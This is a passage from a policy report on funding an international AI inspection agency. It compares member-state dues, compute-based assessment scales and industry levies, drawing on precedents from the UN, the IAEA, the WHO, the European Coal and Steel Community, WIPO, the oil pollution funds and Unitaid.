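The larger weakness is that contributions are voluntary. A company that disliked an assessment could leave, and its competitors would have to decide whether to keep paying for scrutiny that it had avoided. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, shows that a voluntary design can offer some protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board needs further payments to continue, as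 Kalkar and colleagues point out, and only Meta provides them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside expert's review of a financial firm and bill the firm directly, so the reviews need no fund. It can appoint the expert itself or let the firm do so. An AI agency with this power could start inspections before its members had agreed on a levy, with the agency choosing each inspector and the inspected company paying. The agency would still need its own money for staff to decide when to order reviews and to check the results.

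## International agencies paid for by member states

Most international organisations pay their permanent staff from their members' general budgets, as an AI agency would under pooling. The United Nations (UN) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, both depend on assessed contributions. In the summer of 2026, officials at both warned that their organisations had only about two months of cash left.

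### From the budget vote to the bill

Members first vote on the budget. At the UN, a committee of all 193 members negotiates the total, almost always by consensus. The UN then divides the total among members using a scale of assessments, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The UN aims to charge members according to their capacity to pay, so the scale starts from each country's share of world income and gives discounts to poor or heavily indebted countries. From 2025 to 2027, no member pays more than 22 percent or less than 0.001 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. Many other bodies copy these rates. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, follows them as far as it can but has its own ceiling of 25 percent.

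The IAEA also starts from the UN's rates. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts total contributions for 2026 at €439 million and the United States' base rate at 25 percent. About 39 percent of the total pays for safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. These figures don't support the complaint by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) that safeguards take most of the regular budget.

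Poorer members of the IAEA have long paid less than their full share of safeguards costs, and 32 richer members make up the difference. The agency has been phasing out this arrangement, called shielding, since the 2000s. Of its 180 members, 122 still count as shielded, but only the last group in the phase-out gets a discount. Those countries now pay 88 percent of their normal rate for safeguards, and their 25-year transition should end in 2032. Countries without frontier developers would probably ask an AI agency for similar relief, arguing that they shouldn't have to pay for inspecting other countries' companies. The IAEA's experience suggests that such relief should have an end date from the start.

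IAEA dues are payable within 30 days of the bill or on the first day of the year, whichever is later. At both the IAEA and the UN, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. This penalty is mild. A state that owed $110 million a year to a $500 million agency could pay nothing for two years before its vote was at risk. It could then keep its vote by paying one year's dues every year while staying just under two years behind, leaving the agency permanently short of nearly $220 million.

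Some organisations are stricter. The commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty suspends a member's vote after 365 days. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) charges interest at 3 percent a year from the fourth month and 6 percent from the seventh. On those terms, a state that paid its $110 million on the last day of the year would owe about $4 million in interest. That might persuade a careless finance ministry to pay on time, but a government that is deliberately withholding its dues can withhold the interest too.

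### Who had paid by autumn 2026

By 18 August 2026, 129 of the UN's 193 members, not including China, had paid that year's dues in full, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. In October members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, equal to 42 percent of a year's spending, and one member owed more than 90 percent of that, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The article reports a speech by India's delegate, who didn't name the United States but clearly meant it. The arrears were down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, mainly because the United States paid $725 million in September.

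The shortage has forced deep cuts. In May 2025 the UN was already freezing hiring and scaling back services (Global Issues' *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025)). Singapore's delegate told a UN committee that by that autumn the organization could spend only 83 percent of its approved budget. Members then approved a 2026 budget $270 million smaller than the 2025 one (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). The UN has since cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, and the Secretary-General has proposed a further 1.2 percent reduction for 2027 (Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026)).

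The IAEA ran short of money more recently. In May 2026 the EU (2026) said members owed the agency an unprecedented €124.2 million in dues, nearly a third of the total bill for 2025. A month later more than half the members had not paid for 2026, and the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe about 45 percent of the budget, and The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* blames both for paying later and later. The agency still used 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, so the unpaid dues seem to have depleted its cash before they affected inspections.

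The United States also owes money to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). By the end of August 2026 it had paid none of that year's dues and owed $156 million plus €102 million in all, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). In October Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that two weapons inspectorates faced American funding limits even though the State Department had identified both as directly advancing national security. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had already run short of cash in 2001 and carried out fewer inspections than it had planned.

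### Late payment

China paid its 2025 dues to the UN in full, but only on 29 October (Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025)). The United States pays late even in good years, because since the 1980s it has generally paid each calendar year's dues from the budget for the fiscal year that begins that October. The money therefore arrives at least nine months into the year.

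An agency can survive a late payment if it has enough cash in reserve. If a member that owes 20 percent of a $500 million budget doesn't pay until the end of October, the agency will by then be about $83 million short for ten months of spending. The IAEA wants to enlarge its reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, which would be $42 million for an agency with a $500 million budget. Members would have to supply the reserve, so the ones that pay on time would be lending money to the ones that don't.

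Until 2026, a UN accounting rule made the problem worse. Suppose the agency budgets $500 million and a member that owes 22 percent pays nothing, so the agency spends only the $390 million it receives. The rule treated the missing $110 million as unspent money and credited it to all members, including the defaulter, against future bills. The next year's bills would total $390 million. If the same member again paid nothing, the agency would receive $304 million, even though every other member had paid in full.

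On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended for four years the UN's practice of returning unspent money that it did not actually hold. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). An AI treaty could avoid the problem by including a rule from the start that only unspent money actually held is returned.

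A passed-on levy might reduce late payment, because a treasury could transfer the receipts every month without waiting for an annual budget. But a ministry can also delay such transfers, as happened with Ghana's health insurance scheme.

### Budgets held flat by agreement

Even if every member pays promptly, the budget they agreed on may be too small. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps spending at zero nominal growth, so the budget doesn't rise with inflation, although demand for the agency's services is increasing. In the 1980s, a group of large Western contributors began pressing UN bodies to limit budget growth to inflation, and they later opposed any growth at all.

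At 3 percent inflation, a budget frozen at $500 million buys only $431 million worth of work after five years and $372 million after ten. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated flat budgets were unsustainable. It said safeguards would probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing, but it then supported the flat budget for the sake of consensus.

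For AI, this may be the most serious of the three weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors face more work each year, but the number of advanced AI systems is growing much faster than the number of reactors. A fixed-rate levy would have an advantage here because its revenue would grow with the industry without a new vote, although it could also raise more than the agency needs.

### Withholding and withdrawal

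Some governments refuse to pay because they object to what an organisation does. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day review of treaties and American funding for international organisations, according to Arms Control Today's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. In January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 organisations. The United States also withholds specific sums from bodies it still belongs to. The Jerusalem Post put these "policy-based withholdings" at about $153.4 million, including $10.6 million for the UN Human Rights Council, which the US government accuses of bias against Israel.

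A legislature's vote doesn't guarantee payment. In August 2025 President Trump asked to cancel $521 million that Congress had already approved for dues to international organisations. He made the request so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money expired before Congress acted. Earmarking an AI levy would not prevent this unless the law also removed the president's discretion over the transfer. A right to sue over missed payments might help, though courts may be reluctant to intervene in foreign affairs.

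Withholding can also work as a tactic. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of old UN debts, but made most of the money conditional on a lower American share and other reforms. The next year, members cut the ceiling on any one member's share of the UN budget from 25 to 22 percent, and the other members have paid the difference ever since.

The voting penalty seems to have some force. A former UN official told Reuters in August 2026 that the United States would probably lose its General Assembly vote in January unless it made further payments. It paid $725 million in September, though the timing doesn't prove that the vote was the reason. The penalty would not affect its veto in the Security Council. For a similar penalty to work at an AI agency, the vote would have to matter to the country with the most frontier companies, for example because the agency's board decided which countries'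 inspections counted as valid.

### The World Health Organization's attempt at steadier funding

Governments can also make an organisation's income more reliable. In 2020–21, assessed contributions supplied only about a sixth of the World Health Organization's budget. In May 2022 its members agreed to raise these contributions in stages, to half of the organisation's 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31. They approved a 20 percent increase in 2023 and another 20 percent in May 2025, four months after Trump announced that the United States would leave.

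The two increases together raise the total bill by 44 percent, from $957 million to about $1.38 billion for each two-year budget. The American share was 22 percent. If every other member pays and nobody replaces the American money, the organisation will receive about $1.07 billion. That is 12 percent more than all members owed before the reform, though inflation has offset much of the gain.

The World Health Organization still had to shrink. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 instead of the $5.3 billion first proposed, and the organisation planned to cut more than 2,000 posts. This was mostly because it lost voluntary contributions from the United States. The United States gave about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, of which only a little over $200 million was dues, so its departure removed about five times as much in voluntary contributions as in dues. Higher dues from the remaining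 members could not fill a gap of that size in three years.

This is good evidence that states will sometimes pay more for stability, even in a bad year for foreign aid. But it took a pandemic to get them to agree, and the reform works slowly. An AI agency would do better to start with high assessed contributions than to depend on gifts and hope to replace them later.

### What donors' conditions do to an agency

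Voluntary funding also changes who runs an organisation. Political scientist Erin Graham's *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how UN rules that let donors restrict their contributions shifted decisions away from bodies where all members vote. A donor and an agency could instead agree on a project between themselves, so members could fund priorities that would never have won a majority.

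The Korea Times article describes how governments that insisted on a flat budget for the IAEA gave extra money for the programmes they considered vital. This let them limit the agency's general work while expanding the parts they liked. The EU says nuclear security still relies too heavily on such gifts. An AI agency funded this way might have plenty of money to test Chinese models and very little to test American ones, or the reverse, depending on which government gave more.

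Donors who restrict how an agency uses their money may get more control but worse results. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Projects with donor-restricted money performed worse and were less cost-effective, probably because of the extra reporting and supervision. Donors may also choose harder projects, which would make restricted funding look less effective than it is. For the World Bank, the researchers used a statistical method designed to reduce this bias and found the same result.

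Inspection differs from building roads or clinics, and a gift restricted to a specific laboratory might cause little trouble. The greater danger is that the agency will avoid offending a donor. Curl reports that some observers suspect the World Health Organization was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. Nobody has proved this, but even a false suspicion of this kind damages an inspectorate's credibility. Curl therefore wants an AI organisation to be able to perform its core functions without voluntary money.

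He also cites three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. An organisation should require several donors for each project, cap the share of a programme that any one donor can fund, and list in advance the restrictions it will accept. With a cap of 25 percent, for example, a government that wanted a $20 million testing programme would need others to provide $15 million. The rules are partly meant to make gifts harder to collect.

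### Charging states by their compute

The UN bases its members' contributions on their ability to pay. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, bases them mainly on participation in the industry, measured by the tonnage of each state's registered fleet. Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay the UN at or near its minimum rate, but they are among the IMO's largest contributors because so many foreign owners register ships there. They can afford this because their registries charge the owners fees, so the industry bears much of the cost, although the IMO bills only states and no treaty earmarks the fees.

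Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that declares chemical weapons normally pays the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for the inspections that verify their destruction. Slow reimbursements contributed to the OPCW's cash shortage in 2001, so charging the state that makes inspections necessary does not guarantee prompt payment.

A scale based on computing power would divide the bill very differently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its data, and China about 15 percent. The data covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and dates from March 2025, so the shares below are illustrative. The table divides a $500 million budget in four ways.

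| | UN scale | Compute | Compute, with a 25 percent cap | Half UN scale, half compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110 million | $375 million | $125 million | $242.5 million |
| China | $100 million | $75 million | $125 million | $87.5 million |
| All other members | $290 million | $50 million | $250 million | $170 million |

If contributions were based purely on compute, the American bill would more than triple, and all countries except the United States and China would pay about a sixth as much as before. Many people would consider that fair, but the agency would depend mostly on one treasury. The sum of squared shares, the measure of concentration used earlier, would rise from 0.10 to nearly 0.6. The United States, which would pay the most, also has the largest arrears at the UN and fought for years to lower its share there.

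With a 25 percent cap on any member's share, the American bill is only $15 million higher than on the UN scale. China's rises to $125 million, more than it would pay without a cap, because other members have to cover what the United States no longer pays. A cap low enough to keep the agency from depending on one state therefore removes much of the reason for measuring compute.

Smaller members' contributions would change too. A Gulf or Nordic country with cheap electricity and large data centres might pay several times its UN rate, while a rich country with few data centres would pay very little. Contributions would also change quickly. China's rate at the FAO rose from 15.3 percent in 2025, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025), to 20 percent in 2026, reflecting several years of economic growth. A few large data centres could change a small country's share by as much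 in one year, so members would probably want to average the figures over several years, as the World Trade Organization does with trade.

Members have less to lose by leaving an AI agency than by leaving the International Maritime Organization. A ship without certificates that meet international rules can't easily enter foreign ports, so flag states need the organisation whatever it charges them. A country with many data centres would accept a high bill only if its companies needed the agency's approval to sell abroad.

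### Why governments still prefer dues

Despite these problems, assessed contributions have advantages that would be hard to match with an earmarked levy. Members consent to the budget and can see what it buys. If the agency needs $600 million next year because developers have released a dangerous new kind of model, members can vote for that amount without changing a tax or depending on how well the industry did that year. If the agency wastes money, they can cut its budget without repealing anything. That control also explains the flat budgets, so it is an advantage only when most members want the agency to do its job.

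Unpaid dues also remain a debt, which a later government may pay, as the United States did with part of its arrears in 1999 and 2026. The agency can't spend that money in the meantime, but it can use the debt in bargaining. If a legislature repeals a levy, there is no such debt for the years after repeal.

Above all, dues require no new tax, so members don't have to define compute, agree on a tax rate or win a majority in every legislature for taxing AI. Based on the FAO's contribution rates for 2026, an agency with a $500 million annual budget would cost Germany about $28 million a year if every country joined, and about $49 million if the United States and China stayed out. Germany could pay either amount from its general budget without needing tax information from American companies.

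## International bodies with their own levies and fees

A few international bodies raise money from companies or travellers instead of relying entirely on their members' budgets.

| Body | Who pays | Who sets the rate | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | Coal and steel producers | The Community's executive, up to a limit in the treaty | The executive, through banks |
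| World Intellectual Property Organization | Applicants for patents, trademarks and designs | Member states | National patent offices and the organisation itself |
| Oil pollution compensation funds | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea | Member states, according to the year's claims | The funds |
| Adaptation Fund | Developers of carbon-credit projects | Member states | The UN's credit registry, which keeps a share of the credits for the World Bank to sell |
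| Unitaid | Air passengers in some countries | Each country's legislature | National authorities, through airlines |

### The European Coal and Steel Community

France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952 to put the two industries under common rules. Its executive, the High Authority, could regulate, fine and tax producers. The High Authority is the closest precedent for an AI agency that charges the companies it inspects.

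The tax was a levy on output. The High Authority could set any rate up to 1 percent by itself, but a higher rate needed a two-thirds majority in the Council of national ministers. Companies paid the Community directly and attached a statement justifying the amount. A late payer risked a surcharge of up to 5 percent for each quarter's delay, according to Maufort in *The resources of the ECSC*. A very small office handled collection. The first payers included 574 mining companies and 434 iron and steel companies, and 20 banks received the money, according to De Feo (2015) in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*.

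The treaty also limited the levy to administration, research, help for workers who lost their jobs, and support for the Community's lending. Governments had no vote on the total and could not move the money to other purposes, so the levy began as a nearly pure case of strong earmarking.

#### The rate

The levy started at 0.3 percent, and the ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 3-52* (1952) scheduled increases every two months up to a maximum of 0.9 percent. The High Authority set the early rate close to the treaty limit to build a reserve, then cut it to 0.35 percent by July 1957. CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)* shows that the rate stayed between 0.2 and 0.35 percent from then until the end of 1995. The 0.25 percent used earlier as an example of an AI levy falls within that range.

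An AI agency that built its reserve in this way would charge companies the most in its first years, when it had produced the fewest results.

Politicians gained influence over the levy without any change to the treaty. The treaty gave governments no say over a rate below 1 percent, but De Feo found that the High Authority always consulted the Council first. In 1955 it agreed with the Council to cut the rate without telling the Community's parliamentary assembly, whose members accused it of giving up its independence. From 1957 it consulted the assembly too. A few years later, the assembly's budget committee asked for 0.30 percent instead of 0.35, and the High Authority adopted the lower rate.

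The Community billed companies per tonne on a fixed scale, which it revised every year. A company's bill depended on how much it produced, not on its selling price. An AI levy could copy this with a fixed charge per unit of computing power. A price war would then not affect the agency's income until the next revision, but a fall in computing use would reduce it.

The levy also helped the Community to borrow. By June 1978 its long-term loans came to 4.36 billion units of account, about 43 times that year's levy, according to *On the fixing of the ECSC levies* (Schreiber, 1978). The Community lent the money on to companies, so the levy did not have to repay all of it, but lenders still cared about the levy. When members of the European Parliament proposed delaying its collection by a few months to help producers, the responsible commissioner refused because the delay might make borrowing harder.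 An AI agency with its own levy could similarly borrow to build a secure computing centre. An agency funded by annual dues would find that harder unless its members guaranteed the loan.

#### The steel crisis

The European steel industry fell into a deep slump from the mid-1970s, which tested the levy under the conditions that worry critics of earmarking. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's work. The table combines figures from Schreiber and from Schon's *On the fixing of the ECSC levy rate* (1982). Amounts are in millions of ECU, the forerunner of the euro, or the ECU's earlier equivalent. The 1982 income figures are forecasts.

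| Year | Levy rate | Levy income | Estimated need | Levy as a share of need | Extra money from governments or the general European budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.29 percent | 101 | 273 | 37 percent | 28 |
| 1979 | 0.29 percent | 103 | 257 | 40 percent | 28 |
| 1980 | 0.31 percent | 115 | 211 | 54 percent | 28 |
| 1981 | 0.31 percent | 127 | 249 | 51 percent | 49 |
| 1982 | 0.31 percent | 121 | 324 | 37 percent | 50 |

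The levy's income was fairly steady. It rose in most years, partly because of high inflation, and the only fall was about 4 percent. Having many payers in several countries helped keep it steady. Revenue from British steelmakers alone fell 14 percent in 1982 and rose 33 percent in 1983, even though the rate did not change, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard 1988).

Need rose during the crisis, but the levy did not rise with it. Steel companies were laying off more than 3,000 workers a month in 1978, and the Community helped pay for the workers' retraining and allowances. It expected to spend only 152 million that year, 56 percent of what it thought necessary.

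Raising the levy from 0.29 to 0.38 percent would have closed the 1978 deficit of about 32 million. It would have cost a company with output worth 100 million another 90,000. The Commission could have raised the levy without anyone's approval because the rate was far below the limit, but De Feo reports unanimous opposition to an increase during the crisis. Governments made special contributions instead. Schreiber warned that depending on their decisions would endanger the Community's financial autonomy. By the 1983 budget, the levy supplied only 48 percent of the income.

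A treaty can therefore give an agency the power to tax, but the agency may still be unwilling to use it when the industry is weak. An AI agency would be in a slightly better position, because a slump might require it to do more inspections but would not require it to support thousands of redundant workers.

Some steel and coal companies fell behind on their levies. At the end of 1981, unpaid levies came to 10.2 million ECU, or 8 percent of the year's income, and they reached about 12.5 million the following September. These arrears were small compared with those at the United Nations, and the companies were in one of the worst crises in their industry's history.

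The levy was probably easier to accept because most of the money went back to the two industries and their workers. Of the 268 million ECU in the 1983 budget, only 5 million went to administration. Most of the rest funded research grants, retraining, redundancy payments and cheaper loans. An AI oversight levy would mainly pay inspectors and return little to AI companies, so they might not accept it as readily.

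#### How the levy ended

The treaty had a fixed term of 50 years, and the Commission phased out the levy long before the treaty expired. It lowered the rate each year from 1991 and set it at zero from 1998, because the Community had enough money for its remaining years. The 1996 draft budget was 241 million ECU, down from 331 million a year earlier, according to CORDIS's *ECSC budget for 1996*. *Financing of European Coal and Steel Community* explains that in 2001 the Community still funded a budget of €189 million from interest, reserves and cancelled commitments.

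Governments could have extended the treaty in 2002 but chose not to. Its fixed term worked as a sunset clause, although it took half a century to expire, and the levy ended in an orderly way without a political fight over repeal.

The earmark outlasted both the levy and the Community. Governments transferred the remaining assets, which the Commission expected to total about €1.6 billion, to the wider European Community and reserved the income for coal and steel research. De Feo cites two critics, Groenendijk and Hospers, who objected to keeping this money outside the general budget and fixing its use in advance. The arrangement protects researchers in two old industries even if Europe needs other research more. An AI treaty should specify who gets the reserve if the agency closes. Otherwise, the money could stay earmarked for inspecting a kind of model that no one uses any more.

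De Feo also points out that later European treaties did not allow the institutions to raise such a levy. Six governments had agreed to it for two industries but never extended it to the rest of the economy.

### Patent fees and oil bills

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets most of its income from fees for a service that companies want. An inventor can file one international patent application instead of starting separate procedures in more than 150 countries. The basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, before surcharges and discounts. Fees of all kinds supply more than nine-tenths of WIPO's income, which was expected to be about 950 million francs for 2024 and 2025 together. Members' dues provide about 4 percent.

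Demand for the service is very steady. International patent applications fell by about 5 percent in 2009, after the financial crisis, and did not fall again until 2023, when they dropped by less than 2 percent to about 273,000. No single company accounts for more than a few percent of the applications, so WIPO would lose little revenue if one went bankrupt or stopped filing.

Fee income has not made WIPO independent of its members. They approve its budget every two years and set the patent fee, which they cut by 5 percent in 2008. In 2015 the United States objected to using patent fees to cover the deficit of a separate system it had not joined, which protects product names such as Roquefort. The dispute held up agreement on the budget. The United States pays only a little over 1 million francs a year in dues, so withholding them would not have put much pressure on WIPO. American influence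 came from the country's vote and from the many American companies that use the patent service.

The international oil pollution compensation funds pay people harmed by tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Any company in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute. Governments report the quantities, and the funds bill the companies directly. Unlike a patent applicant, an oil company has no choice about paying and gets no individual service.

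The members' assembly decides how much money the year's claims and administration require, then divides the total by the tonnage. If a spill required £60 million and companies had reported 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be 4 pence a tonne, and a refinery that had received 20 million tonnes would pay £800,000. In a quiet year the charge might be a small fraction of that. Income varies from year to year because it is set to match need, as it is under a cost-recovery assessment.

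Member states keep control of the funds through the assembly, but they don't have to pay the contributions from their own budgets. They must make companies' duty to pay enforceable in national law. The weak point is reporting, since the funds can't bill a company correctly if its government hasn't reported how much oil the company received. When a government falls behind with its reports, the funds can postpone compensation to that country's public authorities until it catches up. This gives governments that might need compensation for cleaning their beaches a good reason to report.

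#### Which model fits an AI agency?

An AI agency could fund itself through fees, as WIPO does, if companies wanted its services. The obvious service would be a single safety certificate that every member state accepted in place of its own inspection. A developer that would otherwise face 20 national tests might gladly pay for one. But WIPO spreads its costs over more than a quarter of a million applications a year. An AI agency that certified only 100 models would need to charge the $5 million fee calculated earlier, and a few companies would pay most of the total. Those companies could also threaten to stay with national regulators if the agency's inspections became too strict.

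At first, the agency would resemble the oil funds more closely. Its members would decide what inspections were necessary, and companies above a size threshold would share the cost whether they wanted the service or not. But the oil funds pay visible victims of spills, whereas an inspectorate would work to prevent accidents, so governments would have less reason to make sure that their companies paid and that their reports were honest. Members could strengthen the incentive by refusing to recognise safety certificates from a country that did not report its AI activity.

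The oil funds are also a useful precedent because they work without the United States, which has its own compensation fund, and without mainland China. They charge the company that receives the oil, not the country that produces it or the owner of the ship. A coalition of countries that use AI could likewise charge companies on its territory that buy or resell large amounts of AI computing or services. A cloud company in Frankfurt would pay according to what it sold in Germany, even if an American developer had trained the models.

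An agency could start with compulsory bills, which don't depend on its reputation, and add fees for certificates once companies found them valuable. The bills should continue to cover the fixed cost of inspectors and computers, because otherwise the agency would need to sell certificates to survive.

### Carbon credits and air tickets

The Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, began with an automatic source of income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn carbon credits by cutting emissions in developing countries. The fund received 2 percent of the credits from most projects, and the World Bank sold them. This income did not require a parliamentary vote or pass through a finance ministry.

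But the fund received credits, not cash, and their price collapsed after 2011. The next table uses approximate market prices and, for simplicity, an assumed 300 million eligible credits issued by the system every year.

| Year | Approximate price of a credit | Value of the fund's 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €12 | €72 million |
| 2011 | €10 | €60 million |
| 2012 | €3 | €18 million |
| 2013 | €0.40 | €2.4 million |

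The fund's income would have fallen by 97 percent with no change in the levy rate or the number of credits. Actual sales brought in nearly $190 million by the end of 2012, but only about $10 million more over the next six years. One cause of the drop was that the European Union, the main buyer, restricted which credits its companies could use. The fund had no power over that decision, just as an AI agency would have none over a large country's decision to limit AI exports or subsidise computing.

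The fund took a share of something whose market price could fall almost to nothing, whereas the Coal and Steel Community calculated its levy from tonnage and a value fixed in advance. A treaty that let AI companies pay in shares or computing credits would expose the agency to the same risk as the fund. Computing credits would be safer if the agency used them for its own tests, but they would not pay inspectors' salaries.

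Governments then had to replace the lost income. They made new pledges of $356 million in 2021, about $230 million in 2022, $192 million in 2023, $133 million in 2024 and $135 million in 2025. The fund's target from 2022 was $300 million a year. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the collapse of the carbon market disrupted the fund's planning and that relying on voluntary contributions made its income more volatile. Both the levy and the voluntary pledges were uncertain sources of income, although the pledges did not fall by as much as 97 percent.

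#### Did France keep its ticket tax for health?

Unitaid began in 2006 and pays for better ways to prevent and treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. France, one of its five founders, introduced a tax on air tickets to help fund it, starting at €1 for an economy flight within Europe. A handful of other countries, including Chile and South Korea, also used ticket levies. Britain instead promised up to €60 million a year from its aid budget over 20 years, subject to Unitaid's performance. Unitaid had no power to tax. The ticket taxes were passed-on levies, and each country decided how much of the revenue to pass on.

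The French tax raised between about €160 million and €185 million a year from 2007 to 2013. Revenue held up well in the recession of 2009, which suggests that a small charge on many purchases can be a steady source of money. It did not hold up as well in the pandemic, when a health agency had the most reason to want extra money. The tax is charged on each ticket, and passenger traffic at French airports fell by about 70 percent in 2020.

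France reserved much of its ticket tax revenue for development, but the money went into a wider fund that supported vaccines and other causes as well as Unitaid. France gave Unitaid about €110 million a year in the early 2010s and €85 million a year from 2020 to 2022. A cap limited the fund's share of the tax to €210 million a year, and any revenue above that went elsewhere in the state's accounts.

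France's earmark for its development fund ended in 2025. A 2021 reform of French budget law had restricted earmarked taxes to bodies with their own legal personality, which the fund lacked. The government replaced the fund's revenue from two earmarked taxes, on air tickets and financial transactions, with an ordinary budget line of €738 million, equal to the sum of the caps on the two earmarks. Later budgets can change that amount. In March 2025 the tax on an economy ticket within Europe rose from €2.63 to €7.40, and the government expected the increase to raise roughly €800 million a year for general spending.

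French air passengers, like British motorists, still pay a tax whose revenue is no longer reserved for its original purpose. A technical reform ended the French earmark for global health without any government having to campaign against that cause. An AI levy collected by national treasuries could undergo the same kind of change, and its supporters might not notice until the money was in the general budget. A treaty obligation to pay a fixed sum would protect the agency better than a national law that names it as the beneficiary.

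### Why states resist international taxes

Unlike France, which agreed to a levy and later took the revenue back, some governments object from the start. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, suggested that small charges on international travel or currency trading could fund the UN. American senators responded with a bill to stop US contributions if the UN tried to tax Americans.

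The idea reached American law in 1999, when Congress offered to pay part of the country's old UN debts on certain conditions. One was that neither the UN nor its agencies had taxed American nationals or, since October 1996, officially promoted a plan to do so. The law exempted fees that did not amount to a tax, and it exempted WIPO by name. The condition applied only to that payment, but it shows what Congress would tolerate. An AI agency inside the UN system could probably charge an American company for a certificate the company had requested, but a levy of 0.25 percent on the company's sales would look much more like the tax that Congress had in mind.

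In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization agreed on a plan that would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go into an international fund instead of national treasuries. Estimates put the revenue at more than $10 billion a year, at least 20 times what an AI enforcement agency might need.

Six months later, a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked formal adoption, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The United States had threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision by a year. They met again in London in the first week of December 2026. The closing session approved a weaker text, but on 4 December members postponed adoption again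 and will continue talks in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported that the earliest any charge could now start is 2029.

Part of the dispute is about consent. Under the organisation's usual procedure, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can adopt a change, which then takes effect unless enough members object by a deadline. This works well for technical rules on lifeboats or fuel tanks, but a government may be less willing to accept it when the change creates a charge on its shipowners. In 2025 the United States argued that the plan should take effect only after members had explicitly accepted it. An AI treaty could use the quick procedure to update a list of dangerous capabilities, but require explicit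 acceptance for any increase in the levy above an agreed limit. The Coal and Steel Community's levy had a similar limit of 1 percent.

Control of the revenue seems to be a smaller obstacle than opposition to the levy itself. The World Resources Institute reports that most countries supported the core design, including the revenue fund, but that differences with a handful prevented agreement. The United States rejects any global carbon levy and proposes a voluntary reward scheme. Letting governments keep the money might win over some hesitant members, but it would not satisfy a government that opposes the charge.

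The Coal and Steel Community avoided this kind of fight because its six founders put the levy in the original treaty, and countries that disliked it did not join. Britain stayed out, though it objected to supranational authority in general. The shipping plan would add a charge to a long-established organisation with more than 170 members, including several major oil exporters. An AI coalition that wants a levy should include it at the start, even at a very low rate, because adding one after the United States or China had joined would probably be harder.

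### The UN's and Oxford's designs for AI funds

The UN has considered an AI fund that the technology industry would partly pay for, but the money would go to development rather than oversight. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which the Secretary-General published in July 2025, proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would give countries with almost no AI capacity a minimum of skills, data, computing power and usable models.

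One proposal is for a group of large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $500 million would require $1 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $5 trillion at the lower one. Presenting the payment as a donation instead of a tax avoids the American objection, but it makes the income less secure because any platform could leave after a bad year or a disagreement. The report cites the air-ticket charge as an inspiration and says it has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, but passengers were required to pay that charge.

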